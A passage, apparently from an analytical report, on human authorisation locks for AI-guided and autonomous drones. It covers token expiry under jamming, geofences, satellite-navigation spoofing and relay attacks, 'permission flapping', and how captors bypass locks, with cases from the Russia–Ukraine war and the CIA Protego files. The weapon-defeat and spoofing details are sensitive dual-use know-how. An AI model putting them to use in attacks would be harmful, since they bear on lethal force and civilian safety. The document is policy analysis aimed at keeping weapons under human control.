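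Even a token tied perfectly to the right vehicle would not account for the people around it. In Kabul, a child appeared on video two minutes before the launch, long after the team had chosen the car as its target. To respond to such a change, a person must keep watching until the last moments and still be able to stop the attack, which for a drone in flight requires a working radio link.

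## Can a human command stay current when the radio link is lost?

Armies want autonomous weapons largely because enemies jam radio links. *AI and autonomy in contested operations* (Daniels, 2026) advises the US military to assume that connectivity will be poor or absent in most future operations. In 2024, according to The Christian Science Monitor, a Ukrainian official estimated that most units flying first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera, hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time. The official named jamming as the main problem and predicted that AI guidance would raise the hit rate to about 80 percent, which would roughly halve the number of drones needed for each hit.

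A drone that can operate without its operator cannot receive a cancellation while it is out of contact. The token's lifetime is therefore the only firm limit on how old the last human decision can be when the drone strikes.

### Choosing a lifetime

A drone flying at 150 kilometers per hour that loses its link just after receiving a 20-minute token can fly 50 kilometers before the token expires. The Hornet, a Ukrainian attack drone described in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, can reach 200 kilometers per hour, so it could cover about 67 kilometers in that time. A stored boundary can keep the warhead unarmed along most of that route if the drone can tell where it is, but the order may still be 20 minutes old when the drone is inside the boundary.

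A shorter-lived token keeps the order more current but expires during more outages. Suppose outage lengths follow an exponential distribution with a mean of five minutes, so the link is equally likely to return in the next minute however long it has been down. The share of outages longer than t minutes is then e^(−t/5).

The last column of the table covers the case where the commander cancels the attack just as the link drops. The cancellation takes effect when the link returns or the token expires, whichever comes first.

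| Token lifetime | Distance at 150 km/h | Outages that outlast the token | Average delay before a cancellation takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 5 km | 67% | 1.6 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 12.5 km | 37% | 3.2 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 25 km | 13.5% | 4.3 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 50 km | 1.8% | 4.9 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 100 km | 0.03% | 5.0 minutes |

On these assumptions, going from 10 minutes to 20 cuts the share of outages that lock the weapon from about one in seven to one in 55, and lengthens the average delay by only 35 seconds. But it also doubles the longest possible delay, and a commander who has just learned that refugees have entered the area will care more about that than about the average.

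Real outages may have the same average length but a different distribution. If nine in ten lasted about a minute and the rest averaged 41 minutes, the average would still be five minutes. About 7.8 percent would outlast a 10-minute token and 6.1 percent would outlast a 20-minute one, so doubling the token's lifetime would help very little.

How long a token must last also depends on where the link fails. If a jammer beside the target covers a radius of 10 kilometers, a drone flying straight in at 150 kilometers per hour is out of contact for the last four minutes, so a five-minute token received at the edge of the jamming is long enough. If the jamming covers the last 50 kilometers, the token must last the full 20 minutes.

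Weapons sent together will also tend to lose contact together. If a commander sends twelve munitions into one valley with a 10-minute token, all twelve will probably lock in about one outage out of seven, rather than one or two locking in each outage.

### Four ways to end permission

An army can end a weapon's permission by letting a token expire, by not renewing it, by sending a cancellation, or by having the weapon abort when it stops receiving a regular signal. These methods differ mainly in what happens when the link is down.

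| Method | Link working | Link down | What the weapon might do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expiry | Permission lasts until the set time | Same | Return if it has enough battery, otherwise land or crash with the warhead safe |
| Repeated renewal | Each message extends permission by a few minutes | Permission ends when the last renewal runs out | Loiter, or fly back toward the operator to regain contact |
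| Cancellation message | Permission ends within seconds | No effect | Disarm, then return or land as the operator directs |
| Abort on silence | Permission lasts while the signal arrives | Permission ends within seconds | Break off and loiter until the signal returns |

Fixed expiry needs only a clock, so it works even on a weapon with no radio. Abort on silence is a form of renewal in which each token lasts a few seconds. It keeps the human command most current, but it is also the easiest for a jammer to exploit.

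Frequent renewal helps against occasional lost messages. If an officer's device renews a 10-minute token every minute, the drone has to miss nine renewals in a row before its permission lapses. If each message independently had an even chance of arriving, all nine would be lost once in 512 cases. But a jammer blocks consecutive messages, so frequent renewal gives much less protection against jamming.

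A jammer blocks every message, including cancellations that an enemy under attack has no reason to block. Jamming meant to protect a group of soldiers can therefore leave a weapon following an order that the other side has already withdrawn, perhaps because civilians have arrived. A cancellation message is useful because it acts quickly when the link works, but an army also needs its orders to expire at a set time in case the message is blocked.

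The lock should also distinguish a cancelled order from a lost link. Fernandez (2026), in *Operationalizing Reconstructive Authority*, makes this distinction for software agents, such as a program that transfers money. The program denies an action if it can establish that permission is absent. If it cannot determine whether permission exists, it halts, looks for the missing information and tries again. By the same reasoning, a drone should stay unarmed after a cancellation until it gets a new order, but if it has only lost contact, it can resume when a renewal arrives.

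Fernandez's rule is stricter than a token because the program has to work out afresh, from current information, whether it has permission immediately before each action. A drone that followed this rule would halt as soon as it lost contact, since it could not check whether the commander had changed their mind. An army that uses a 10-minute token accepts up to ten minutes without this check so that the weapon can work through short outages.

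Someone has to decide before launch what a weapon will do if it loses permission in flight. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists fallback actions that include reducing speed, halting temporarily, returning to the start and entering a final safe state. *ECM Contracts* (2026) proposes that each software module in a robot declare such actions in advance, along with the conditions for handing control to a person.

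Each option costs something on an expendable drone:

- **Return.** If a Hornet's range were exactly 100 kilometers, it could not get home once it had flown 50, which takes 15 minutes at 200 kilometers per hour. Many expendable drones also have no means of landing gently.
- **Loiter.** The drone may regain contact, but it uses up its battery and gives the enemy time to shoot it down.
- **Land.** The enemy may find the drone first, with its lock and keys inside.
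- **Disarm and crash.** The warhead stays safe, but a falling aircraft can still injure someone.

In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett of the Army Cyber Institute suggests a variation on returning. A reconnaissance drone that loses its link continues its preset tasks until it has something to report. It then flies back to where the jamming began and on toward its operator until it regains contact. An armed drone could do the same to get a renewal, but from 10 kilometers inside the jammed area, the round trip at 150 kilometers per hour would take eight minutes of a flight that might last only twenty.

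### Regaining permission after jamming

A weapon that gives up its permission to attack needs a rule for regaining it when conditions improve. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposed one in August 2026, also for the Modern War Institute. The example is a loitering munition that loses its data link and reliable satellite navigation while smoke and decoys confuse its sensors. It correctly gives up its permission to attack, but then a clean position update arrives or the target track steadies for a few seconds. If the software treats recovery as the reverse of failure, that one improvement can restore full permission.

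An enemy could exploit this by switching a jammer on and off to make the weapon alternate between "engage" and "do not engage". Oktenli calls this "permission flapping". If the jammer repeatedly transmits for four seconds and pauses for one, a weapon that accepts the first clean reading regains its permission twelve times a minute, each time on a second or less of good evidence. The enemy could also time a pause for when a decoy is in view.

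Oktenli's answer is "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." A weapon loses permission as soon as one required condition fails. To regain it, the weapon needs good evidence that persists, independent confirmation, fresh input from an operator, or some combination of these. Control engineers use a similar method to stop a machine from switching back and forth around a threshold. *Technical-Report: Automating Recoverability Proofs* (2023) recommends that a system return from its backup controller to its normal one only when the risk is well below the level that triggered the switch.

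The proposal describes a design process and sets no fixed recovery time. Designers first list what has to be true for each kind of action, from navigating to attacking, then write separate rules for losing and regaining permission. They tie any restored permission to the evidence behind it, so that the permission lapses if the target track, the navigation solution or the software version changes. Finally, testers try to manipulate the recovery step and plot the weapon's permissions throughout the attack. Oktenli expects a short-range defensive system facing a mass attack to need a different rule from a loitering munition near civilians. The article reports no trials, so nobody can yet say how many legitimate attacks such rules would prevent.

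Slow recovery makes more sense for sensor evidence than for the command. A jammer can let sensor readings look normal for a few seconds, but it cannot forge a signed renewal. A renewal with a valid signature and a current time is good evidence that authority still exists, even if the link fails again a second later. The weapon may still need another half minute to confirm its position and target.

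Critics of the proposal could object that the enemy will jam continuously to create a sanctuary where the weapon may not attack. Oktenli replies that the enemy is already jamming, and that leaving full permission in place "simply converts uncertainty into permission". The weapon should lose only the permissions whose evidence has failed. It might still be able to navigate, follow a target, relay data or return, and might even attack certain kinds of target if several independent onboard sensors agreed.

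This reply only partly solves the problem of a sanctuary. A munition that may only watch a tank cannot stop it, so the army would need another weapon, perhaps artillery aimed at the jammer. Allowing the munition to attack some targets without a link would shrink the sanctuary further, but those attacks would again depend on a human decision made before the link was lost.

Slow recovery can also make jamming easier. If the lock requires ten seconds of unbroken good evidence, a one-second pulse every ten seconds will keep it shut, and the jammer transmits for only a tenth of the time. Oktenli points out that intermittent interference can be cheaper and harder to locate than continuous jamming, which supports the objection as much as the proposal. A more tolerant rule might require good readings in 25 of the last 30 seconds. The one-second pulses would leave 27 good seconds, so the lock would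 open, but jamming for four seconds out of five would leave only six and keep it shut.

### Practice in Ukraine and Russia

Most AI-guided drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine avoid the worst of this problem because a person picks the target shortly before impact. The software then steers the last part of the flight (terminal guidance). *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025) describes drones that lock onto the image of a target and keep flying toward it after the pilot loses contact. Ukraine had introduced dozens of such systems, some on thousands of drones. One pilot said he could mark a car from two or three kilometers away and the drone would adjust to it.

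A drone flying at 150 kilometers per hour covers three kilometers in 72 seconds. Many attacks take less time. Litnarovych's *Ukraine is training AI to hunt Russian targets* describes the terminal phase as the final several hundred meters, and a drone at that speed covers 500 meters in 12 seconds. A two-minute token issued when the pilot marks the target would last long enough for either distance. An army could therefore lock these drones without giving up the main benefit of AI guidance.

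Russia uses terminal guidance on a large scale too. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a report from a Washington think tank, describes the Molniya, a foam and plywood drone that initially cost about $300. After an operator locks onto a target, the drone follows it as a moving object that stands out from its background, without identifying what it is. Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 of one model, the Molniya-2, in September 2025.

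A fiber-optic drone keeps its link to the operator through a cable thinner than fishing line, which it unwinds as it flies. The cable carries video and commands, so there is no radio signal to jam. Russia first used such drones in large numbers in the Kursk region in August 2024, according to *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* (Sutea, 2026). Some can now strike more than 30 kilometers away.

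For a drone controlled by cable, aborting when the signal is lost is a reasonable rule. A lost signal usually means that the cable has broken, which affects one drone, whereas a jammer can cut off every radio-controlled drone in a valley. The cable also lets the operator approve the attack in its last seconds and withdraw the approval if someone walks into view. Even a weapon that waits for its target does not have to be autonomous. Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026) describes the Knyaz Vandal, a Russian fiber-optic drone that crews often leave in ambush up to 40 kilometers away.

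Cables have not replaced radio. A Ukrainian officer interviewed by Ukrainska Pravda estimated that fiber-optic drones made up at most 15 percent of all drones along the front. Most Ukrainian units used them at 15 to 25 kilometers. The spool weighs more than a kilogram, and soldiers complained of shortages and defective drones. Euromaidan Press' *China's fiber optics just made Ukraine's drone advantage disappear* (2025) reports that most systems add a radio backup because other drones can cut the cable by crossing it. A lock on such a drone would need a rule for what happens when the drone switches from the cable to a radio link that the enemy may be jamming.

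Russia's V2U is a loitering munition with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometers, or more than 100 with a gasoline engine. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence said it could "autonomously search for and select targets", according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). CSIS found that V2Us intercepted that June and July carried modems for the mobile phone network, but those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external link.

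A drone without a receiver, such as the later V2U, cannot be sent a renewal or cancellation, so the only time limit that would work on it is a fixed expiry loaded before launch. Even at 150 kilometers per hour, flying the full 60-kilometer range takes 24 minutes, so an army that wanted to use the whole range would have to accept a decision at least that old when the drone arrives.

In May 2025, according to CSIS, seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and then attacked. A lock with a tight boundary around the planned target might have kept their warheads unarmed, but only if the vehicles and civilians were outside that boundary.

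Analysts disagree about whether the V2U is fully autonomous. The CSIS report on Russia's drones says it probably is, based on Ukrainian examinations of wreckage. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 CSIS paper, says nobody has fielded a fully autonomous weapon, though Russia has come closest with the V2U. The two use partly different standards. In *Defining Autonomy*, a fully autonomous machine receives a goal and works out everything else, including its route and how to strike. For an arming lock, the V2U's lack of a receiver matters more than whether it is classed as fully autonomous.

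Other drones without radio links have followed. On July 6, 2026, a Molniya drone killed three civilians at a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, according to *NYT* (2026), Meduza's summary of a New York Times investigation. Ukrainian experts who examined the wreckage found a camera and a small Nvidia computer but no antenna. They believe an operator programs such a drone to fly to a place such as a gas station, where the drone picks the final target, perhaps a propane tank. A lock would probably not have saved the three people, because whoever sent the drone there could also have authorized the attack.

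Ukraine holds that a human must make any decision to strike. But a Ukrainian drone developer has claimed that ten drones cut their own communications link near the town of Chasiv Yar in mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some of them. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Meduza reports that Ukraine's former defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said its forces are testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently.

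Russia and Ukraine evidently both still find a live link to a drone worth having, at least for some targets. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 29, 2025* (2025) cited a Kremlin-affiliated blogger's report that Russian developers had upgraded the Geran-2, a long-range attack drone, so that pilots could steer it in real time. Janes reported that in September 2026 a Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones attacking Russia followed preprogrammed routes, but that some of those sent against high-value targets remained under active control.

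### Data for choosing a lifetime

The right token lifetime depends on how often orders go out of date as well as how long outages last. If 1,000 drones in the exponential example each lose contact just after a renewal, 135 are still out of contact ten minutes later. A 10-minute token locks all 135, while a 20-minute token leaves them able to attack. If commanders have by then cancelled one order in a hundred, one or two of the 135 may attack against their commander's wishes. If they have cancelled one in five, 27 may do so.

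There are no public figures on how often commanders change their minds after launch. Ukrainian and Russian units could find out by recording the time of each launch, cancellation and strike. They would also need to record why the commander cancelled, since calling off an attack on a bus matters much more than calling off one on an empty trench.

Outage records should show the full distribution of lengths, broken down by distance from the target, altitude and type of jamming. An average of five minutes could describe either of the two patterns above, and they lead to different choices. The records should also show which drones lost contact at the same time.

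Ground stations could collect much of this already, but when a drone goes silent and never returns, their logs show only when the outage began, not when it would have ended. The enemy may have shot the drone down, or it may have flown on for half an hour under jamming and hit something. If analysts drop these cases, they will lose many of the longest outages and choose a token lifetime that is too short. If they count every silent drone as jammed for the rest of its planned flight, they will choose one that is too long. Unarmed drones that fly the same routes, record their own reception and come back would give much better data.

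## Can a weapon reliably tell where it is?

An expiry time limits how old an order can be when a drone strikes, and a boundary in the token limits where it can strike. The boundary works only if the drone can determine its own position. Most weapons do this using signals from navigation satellites, such as the American GPS. These signals are so faint when they reach the ground that a nearby transmitter can drown them out or imitate them.

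### How a geofence works

A geofence needs a stored boundary, a position estimate and a rule for doubtful cases. In the valley example, the boundary is a circle with a 3-kilometer radius. Suppose the receiver puts the drone 2.8 kilometers from the center, with an error of up to 100 meters. The true distance is at most 2.9 kilometers, so the drone is inside and the lock can open. If the error could be 500 meters, the true distance could be as much as 3.3 kilometers, so the drone may be outside.

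A lenient lock would open whenever the drone might be inside the valley. With a 500-meter error, it could let the drone arm up to a kilometer beyond the boundary. A strict lock would open only when the drone was certainly inside, so it would never let the drone arm outside the valley. With the same error, it would open only at estimated positions within 2.5 kilometers of the center, which cover 69 percent of the circle. A drone that was really 2.4 kilometers from the center could stay locked because its estimated position might be 2.9 kilometers out. Reducing the error to 100 meters would raise the coverage to 93 percent.

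A geofence's arming rule matters most when the drone has no position. On December 2, 2026, Russia attacked Kyiv with 29 jet-powered drones while Ukrainian transmitters blocked satellite navigation and radio control. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said in The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) that the drones were relying on onboard guidance and attacking essentially "anywhere". The attack killed nine people and damaged four apartment buildings and the German embassy. A strict geofence would have kept a drone unarmed once it lost its position, but Russia would have had to fit one and accept that those attacks would fail.

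A strict rule also lets the defender disarm the weapon by jamming it. Defenders already exploit a simpler rule in some Russian drones, which turn back toward the last place where they had a stable signal. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), a Ukrainian officer says his unit switches its jamming on and off to keep such a drone circling until it runs out of fuel. In what Oktenli calls "permission flapping", the same tactic would make a weapon repeatedly lose and regain its authority to attack.

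### False positions and false times

Each navigation satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time of sending. The receiver measures when the signal arrives and works out the distance, at about 300 meters per microsecond of travel. Its own clock is slightly wrong, so for every satellite:

measured distance = true distance + (speed of light × clock error)

The receiver must solve for four unknowns, its three coordinates and its clock error, so it needs at least four satellites. It calculates position and time together, and false signals can corrupt both.

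Ordinary civilian satellite navigation signals have no protection against forgery. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) explains that neither the satellite's message nor the ranging code, the known pattern a receiver uses to time a signal's arrival, is encrypted. A forger who imitates both can make a receiver report any place and time.

False satellite signals could make an expired token valid again. If a token expired at 14:40 and the signals set the lock's clock back to 14:20, the lock would open again. On a drone, the crew can prevent this by setting the clock through a cable before launch, so that the lock can ignore satellite time. A quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million gains or loses only about a twentieth of a second in 40 minutes.

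A shoulder-fired missile has no power in storage to run a clock, so Small Arms Survey suggested reading the date from satellites at the moment of firing. The lock could save the latest date it has accepted and reject any earlier one. But if someone last switched the missile on in March and its permission ended in June, the lock would still accept a false April date in July.

Position is the harder problem, especially if the lock and the guidance system share a receiver. Suppose false signals shift the reported position by 20 kilometers. The guidance system steers the drone until its reported position is in the permitted valley, but the drone is actually 20 kilometers away. The lock uses the same false position and opens, so the geofence gives no protection. The lock needs a second source of position that the same false signals cannot affect, much as a fuze needs two independent signs of launch.

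A much larger shift has the opposite effect and keeps the weapon locked. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s new air defense system convinces Russian missiles they are in Peru* describes Lima, a Ukrainian system that feeds false coordinates to incoming weapons. A missile with a geofence around Kyiv and a reported position in Peru would stay locked. That would be enough for an army under attack, since any reported position outside the boundary protects it. A thief would have to fake a position inside the boundary, which is harder, but has plenty of time and controls which signals reach the weapon. Small Arms Survey quotes the analyst Aram Nerguizian warning that people who obtained such missiles could quickly find ways to "disable or spoof tracking chips".

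### Defenses against false signals

| Defense | What it adds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted military signals | An enemy without the secret key cannot generate the ranging code | Jamming, rebroadcast, and the need to supply and protect keys |
| Galileo message authentication | Proof that the satellite's orbit and clock data are genuine | Jamming and false arrival times |
| Galileo signal authentication | Authentication of the ranging code as well | Jamming and rebroadcast of the whole signal |
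| Multi-element antennas | Suppression of signals from suspicious directions | Enemies who learn to get around them |
| Inertial sensors | A position without any outside signal | An error that grows with time |
| Matching camera images to maps | A fresh position without any radio signal | Cloud, darkness, snow, open water and complicated software |

Galileo, the European Union's navigation system, authenticates its messages with delayed keys. A satellite sends a message with a tag, and a little later releases the key for checking that tag. A forger cannot make the tag until the key is released, and by then the message is out of date. This works only if the receiver already knows roughly what time it is. If its clock has fallen too far behind, it may accept a tag that a forger made after the key became public.

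An authenticated message does not prove a position, because the receiver calculates its position from when the signal arrives. Suppose someone records a genuine signal and retransmits it one microsecond late. The orbit data and authentication tag are unchanged, so the message passes the check, but the receiver calculates a distance to the satellite that is 300 meters too long. A lock can detect a replayed token by its counter, but a receiver that gets only the late copy of a satellite signal has no earlier copy to compare it with.

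*GalSAS-SDR-SIM* describes a version of this attack in which the forger keeps the genuine message and falsifies only the timing. Galileo's newer service counters it by authenticating the ranging code too. But a relay can rebroadcast an entire signal, including the encrypted code, without being able to read or generate that code.

A very accurate clock can reveal that a signal has been relayed. Relaying a signal over 10 kilometers delays it by at least 33 microseconds. A quartz clock with an error of one part in a million drifts by that much in 33 seconds, so its own error soon hides the delay. An atomic clock accurate to one part in ten billion would drift by only about 0.12 microseconds in twenty minutes, but it could cost more than a cheap drone.

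Russia has relied heavily on better antennas. Real satellites are spread across the sky, so an antenna made of several small elements can suppress signals that arrive from the wrong direction. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* credits 16-element antennas with helping Russia's Shahed attack drones resist Ukrainian interference. A few months later, the head of electronic warfare for Ukraine's land forces said Lima had suppressed antennas with 16 and 32 channels, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem* (2026).

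A weapon can also use a camera to find its position without radio. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery* that Russia has equipped its Geran drones, its own version of the Shahed, to compare the ground with stored Google map imagery. Each successful match gives a new position, so the error does not build up over the flight. But image matching requires complicated software, which the lock's separate circuit should not run. As a compromise, the targeting computer could do the matching, and the lock could accept the result only if it agreed with the lock's own inertial estimate.

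Combining several sources of position data helps only if the weapon compares them. According to the Kyiv Independent, Russian drones and missiles can navigate by tracking their own movement or by sight, but they default to satellites whenever a signal is available. An arming lock should open only when the sources agree on the weapon's location.

### Inertial drift and the safety margin

Inertial sensors measure acceleration and rotation, and a computer uses these measurements to work out how far the weapon has moved since its last known position. Nobody can jam the sensors, but small errors accumulate. Military Machine reports that Ukraine's satellite-guided HIMARS rockets could miss a target the size of a building when Russian interference forced them to rely on inertial backup.

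If the sensor misreads acceleration by a constant amount b, the position error after t seconds is ½bt². A plausible b for a cheap sensor is 0.0098 meters per second squared, a thousandth of the acceleration of gravity. To keep the drone from arming outside the 3-kilometer circle, the officer sets a safety margin of 500 meters, so the lock opens only when the drone's estimated position is within 2.5 kilometers of the center.

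The error reaches 500 meters after about 5 minutes and 20 seconds, when the drone, at 150 kilometers per hour, has flown about 13 kilometers. Doubling the margin to a kilometer extends the time to only seven and a half minutes, and the lock then opens only if the estimated position falls within the inner 44 percent of the circle. A sensor ten times as accurate would keep the error within the original margin for about 17 minutes, a little over three times as long, because the error grows with the square of the time.

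The lock could instead widen the margin as the flight goes on, so that it always equals the largest likely error.

| Time since the last reliable position | Error | Share of the circle where an estimated position opens the lock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 18 m | 99% |
| 2 minutes | 71 m | 95% |
| 5 minutes | 441 m | 73% |
| 10 minutes | 1,764 m | 17% |
| 13 minutes | 2,981 m | Almost none |

This suits a drone better than a fixed margin does, because most of the valley remains open during a short outage. But a 20-minute token would be useless for its last seven minutes if the drone had no other way to find its position. Real drift can also be faster, because errors in measuring rotation add to errors in measuring acceleration.

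The calculation also assumes that the lock has correctly identified when its position was last reliable. If false signals began before the lock detected them, the calculation starts from the wrong position. Comparing satellite and inertial positions will reveal a large discrepancy, but after five minutes the lock cannot distinguish a false position 400 meters off from ordinary drift.

### Diverted drones in 2025 and 2026

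Ukraine's air force has reported diverting up to half the drones in a single attack. Spoofing diverted 95 of 188 on November 26, 2024, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine sends Shahed drones back to Russia and Belarus using spoofing technology*.

No comparable public count seems to cover all of 2025 or 2026. The nearest is from Cascade Systems, the company that makes Lima, which counted 20,500 Shaheds jammed in the 18 months before May 2026, or about 1,140 a month, according to the Politico article *Ukraine’s latest defense against Russian missiles*. This is the seller's own figure, and it omits how many drones Lima failed to affect. A jammed drone may also have kept navigating by other means and hit something. Beskrestnov says electronic warfare can neither bring down a Shahed nor direct it to a chosen area.

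The commander of the unit that operates Lima told the Kyiv Independent that only one of 59 Russian Kinzhal hypersonic missiles had got through. He also said that Iskander ballistic missiles, which used to land within about 10 meters of their targets, had recently missed by 100 meters to over a kilometer. If a lock had shared the Iskander's false position, a 500-meter margin would have covered the smaller misses but not the largest.

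Ukraine's own drones have also gone astray. In 2026, 39 of them entered Estonian airspace on 12 days and six fell in the country, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). Estonia's defense minister, Martin Herem, said Ukraine had used thousands of drones against nearby Russian targets in the same period, so fewer than one in fifty strayed into Estonia.

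The cause is uncertain. Ukraine's foreign ministry apologized and blamed Russian electronic warfare for redirecting the drones, Shepparton News reported. Herem listed Russian interference and mistakes in programming the route as possible causes. *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes* (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026) reports that at least four drones entered Baltic airspace on one November night. Spoofing or a shared routing error could equally explain why drones strayed in groups.

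Whether a geofence would have helped depends on why the drones strayed into Estonia. If someone programmed the wrong route, a boundary around the real target would have kept the warhead unarmed over Estonia, unless someone had copied the mistake into the boundary. If Russian signals falsified the position, the lock would have needed another source of position data. In either case the aircraft would still have come down. One of the drones hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power plant in March, and it could have hit it even with its warhead locked.

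### The CIA's geofenced missile

The most detailed public design for a geofenced missile comes from CIA files dated 2014 and 2015. WikiLeaks published them in 2017 under the project name Protego and described them as a suspected "assassination module" for missiles on aircraft. The files attracted little notice until December 2019, when Wetzels, a Dutch security researcher, discussed them at a conference in Leipzig. In *Harry Potter and the Not-So-Smart Proxy War*, he argued that the files more likely described a way to control weapons that the CIA secretly supplied to foreign fighters.

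The hardware supports this reading. The files mention a gripstock and a battery unit that the user inserts, both of which belong to shoulder-fired missiles. According to an analysis by samvartaka (2017), the launcher would fire only if three signals were all true:

- the weapon was inside the permitted border
- a valid GPS signal was available
- the operating period had not ended

The design therefore followed the strict rule and kept the weapon locked when it could not determine its position. Rebels could not have fired the weapon while an enemy jammed GPS, even from inside the permitted area. The second condition would also have offered little protection against false signals unless the receiver could recognize them as false.

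Critics, including Dillow (2016) in *Wanted*, had already objected that getting a satellite fix could take longer than such a missile's battery lasts. The CIA's design may have avoided this problem. The three signals reached the launcher through a "beacon" connection, so a separate unit with its own battery could have kept a position ready, but the public analysis does not establish that it did.

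Small Arms Survey had suggested another way to avoid the delay. Satellite controllers could broadcast a code from a GPS satellite only while it was over an authorized area, and the missile would treat that code as permission to launch. The boundary would be extremely coarse, since a GPS satellite is visible from about 38 percent of the Earth's surface at any moment.

Wetzels told Reuters it was unclear whether the CIA's plan ever got past the design stage, and called geofencing "not a watertight solution", according to The Business Standard's *CIA devised way to restrict missiles given to allies*. The CIA declined to comment.

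### Boundaries that a company controls

People have much more experience with geofences on civilian drones. DJI, a large Chinese drone maker, introduced one in 2013 to keep customers' drones away from places such as airports and prisons. On January 13, 2025, it replaced its no-fly zones in the United States with "enhanced warning zones". The app still warns the pilot but no longer stops the flight, as Engadget's *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones* reported. DJI had begun similar changes in Europe a year earlier.

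DJI (2025) argued that operators bear final responsibility under aviation rules, and that drones now broadcast an identity that helps the authorities enforce those rules. It did not say that the geofence had failed technically. It also maintains that the system was always educational, although the old zones physically prevented some flights.

The change took one software update, which a customer installed by tapping a button. A manufacturer, or anyone who could imitate its updates, could make a military geofence advisory in the same way unless the weapon also had a separate lock circuit and required a signed token.

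Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, shows how a company can impose a limit from outside the weapon. Russian forces had been mounting Starlink terminals on drones so pilots could steer them in real time over long distances. In early 2026, Ukraine limited service in the country to registered terminals. It also restricted those terminals to stationary use or low speeds, according to *Countering russian drones* (2026) by Ukraine's Ministry of Defence.

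With this control, the network can refuse an unregistered terminal even if the drone's own receiver gives a false position, and a captor who rewires the warhead still has no connection. But the speed limit would also make a registered terminal useless on a fast Ukrainian drone.

SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink on February 1. The Institute for the Study of War judged in *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) that the block was already hampering Russian attacks on distant supply routes but unlikely to stop attacks closer to the front. Russian forces were looking for substitutes, including networks in which drones relay one another's signals. The block could not affect a drone that needs no connection, such as the later V2U.

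## Can a lock survive capture of the weapon?

An enemy who captures a drone can take it to a workshop and spend weeks trying to defeat the lock, while one who jams the drone or feeds it a false position usually has only minutes.

An attacker can defeat a lock by picking it, which makes it open as though the right key were present, or by bypassing it, which leaves it shut, as a car thief does by connecting the ignition wires. Long codes, digital signatures and limits on wrong tries make an arming lock harder to pick, but they don't stop an attacker from cutting it out of the circuit.

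### How nuclear designers dealt with bypassing

The first PALs were attached to the weapon's wiring, and designers recognized that an intruder could wire around them fairly easily. The designers therefore buried the locks deep inside the weapon, so that an intruder would have to take it apart and put it back together to bypass them. In one design they also disguised the switch, so that its function was unclear without the manual.

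Burying the lock inside the weapon only delays a patient intruder, who can still dig it out. In 1961 scientists at Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, decided to make the weapon useless if anyone interfered with the lock, rather than try to build an indestructible lock. Wiesner told Kennedy in 1962 that protection against seizure was not yet possible, but by 1964 the approach had proved workable. In later weapons, a protective skin surrounds the PAL or the whole weapon, and piercing it causes irreparable damage. After a bypass attempt or too many false codes, the weapon has to go back to the factory for reassembly.

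Peter Stein and Peter Feaver wrote in *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987) that these designs were believed to prevent even someone with the weapon, a set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory from setting it off without the code. No public test confirms this. In 1976 an admiral told Congress only that PALs "reduce the probability" of an unauthorized detonation. The 1987 claim also covers only the weapon as built, and a state that captured one might still use its nuclear material in a different bomb.

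### What carries over to a drone

A nuclear warhead works only if its parts act together very precisely, so a small amount of internal damage can ruin it. Conventional explosive is far less delicate. Even if a drone's lock destroys itself along with the fuze and the computer, the captor could still use the explosive charge in an improvised bomb.

The other parts are useful too. A cheap drone typically has a separate flight controller (the small computer that keeps it in the air), motors, radio, camera and warhead. Soldiers can replace a broken part in minutes, and a captor can replace the part that contains the lock just as quickly. A captor who replaces both the flight controller and the warhead does not need to defeat the lock.

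Small Arms Survey lists several ways to make a lock in a shoulder-fired missile resist tampering:

- packaging that only special tools can open
- hard, heat-resistant resin around the electronics
- components that crumble if someone takes them apart incorrectly
- software that erases itself after improper access

It warns that none of these measures is enough if a captor can bypass or replace the parts that fire the missile. It therefore proposes that the authorization carry data the missile needs, which a box buried in the weapon would decrypt. The battery and trigger assembly could also exchange codes, which would stop fighters from substituting an improvised power supply. If authorization failed, the trigger assembly could send the missile faulty guidance instructions.

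This approach suits a missile because a militia can't easily replace its heat-seeking guidance. A quadcopter, however, will fly with a controller from a hobby shop. Its designer could at least protect the original warhead by sealing the lock, fuze and explosive into a single block, but soldiers could then no longer fit different warheads to the same fuze.

### Four aims of a captor

Besides firing the weapon, a captor might want to forge orders to the owner's other weapons, copy the captured weapon's design, or learn its weaknesses, such as the radio frequencies it uses. The usual protections differ in which of these aims they work against.

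| Captor's aim | Lock | Separate key for each weapon | Key erasure | Self-destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
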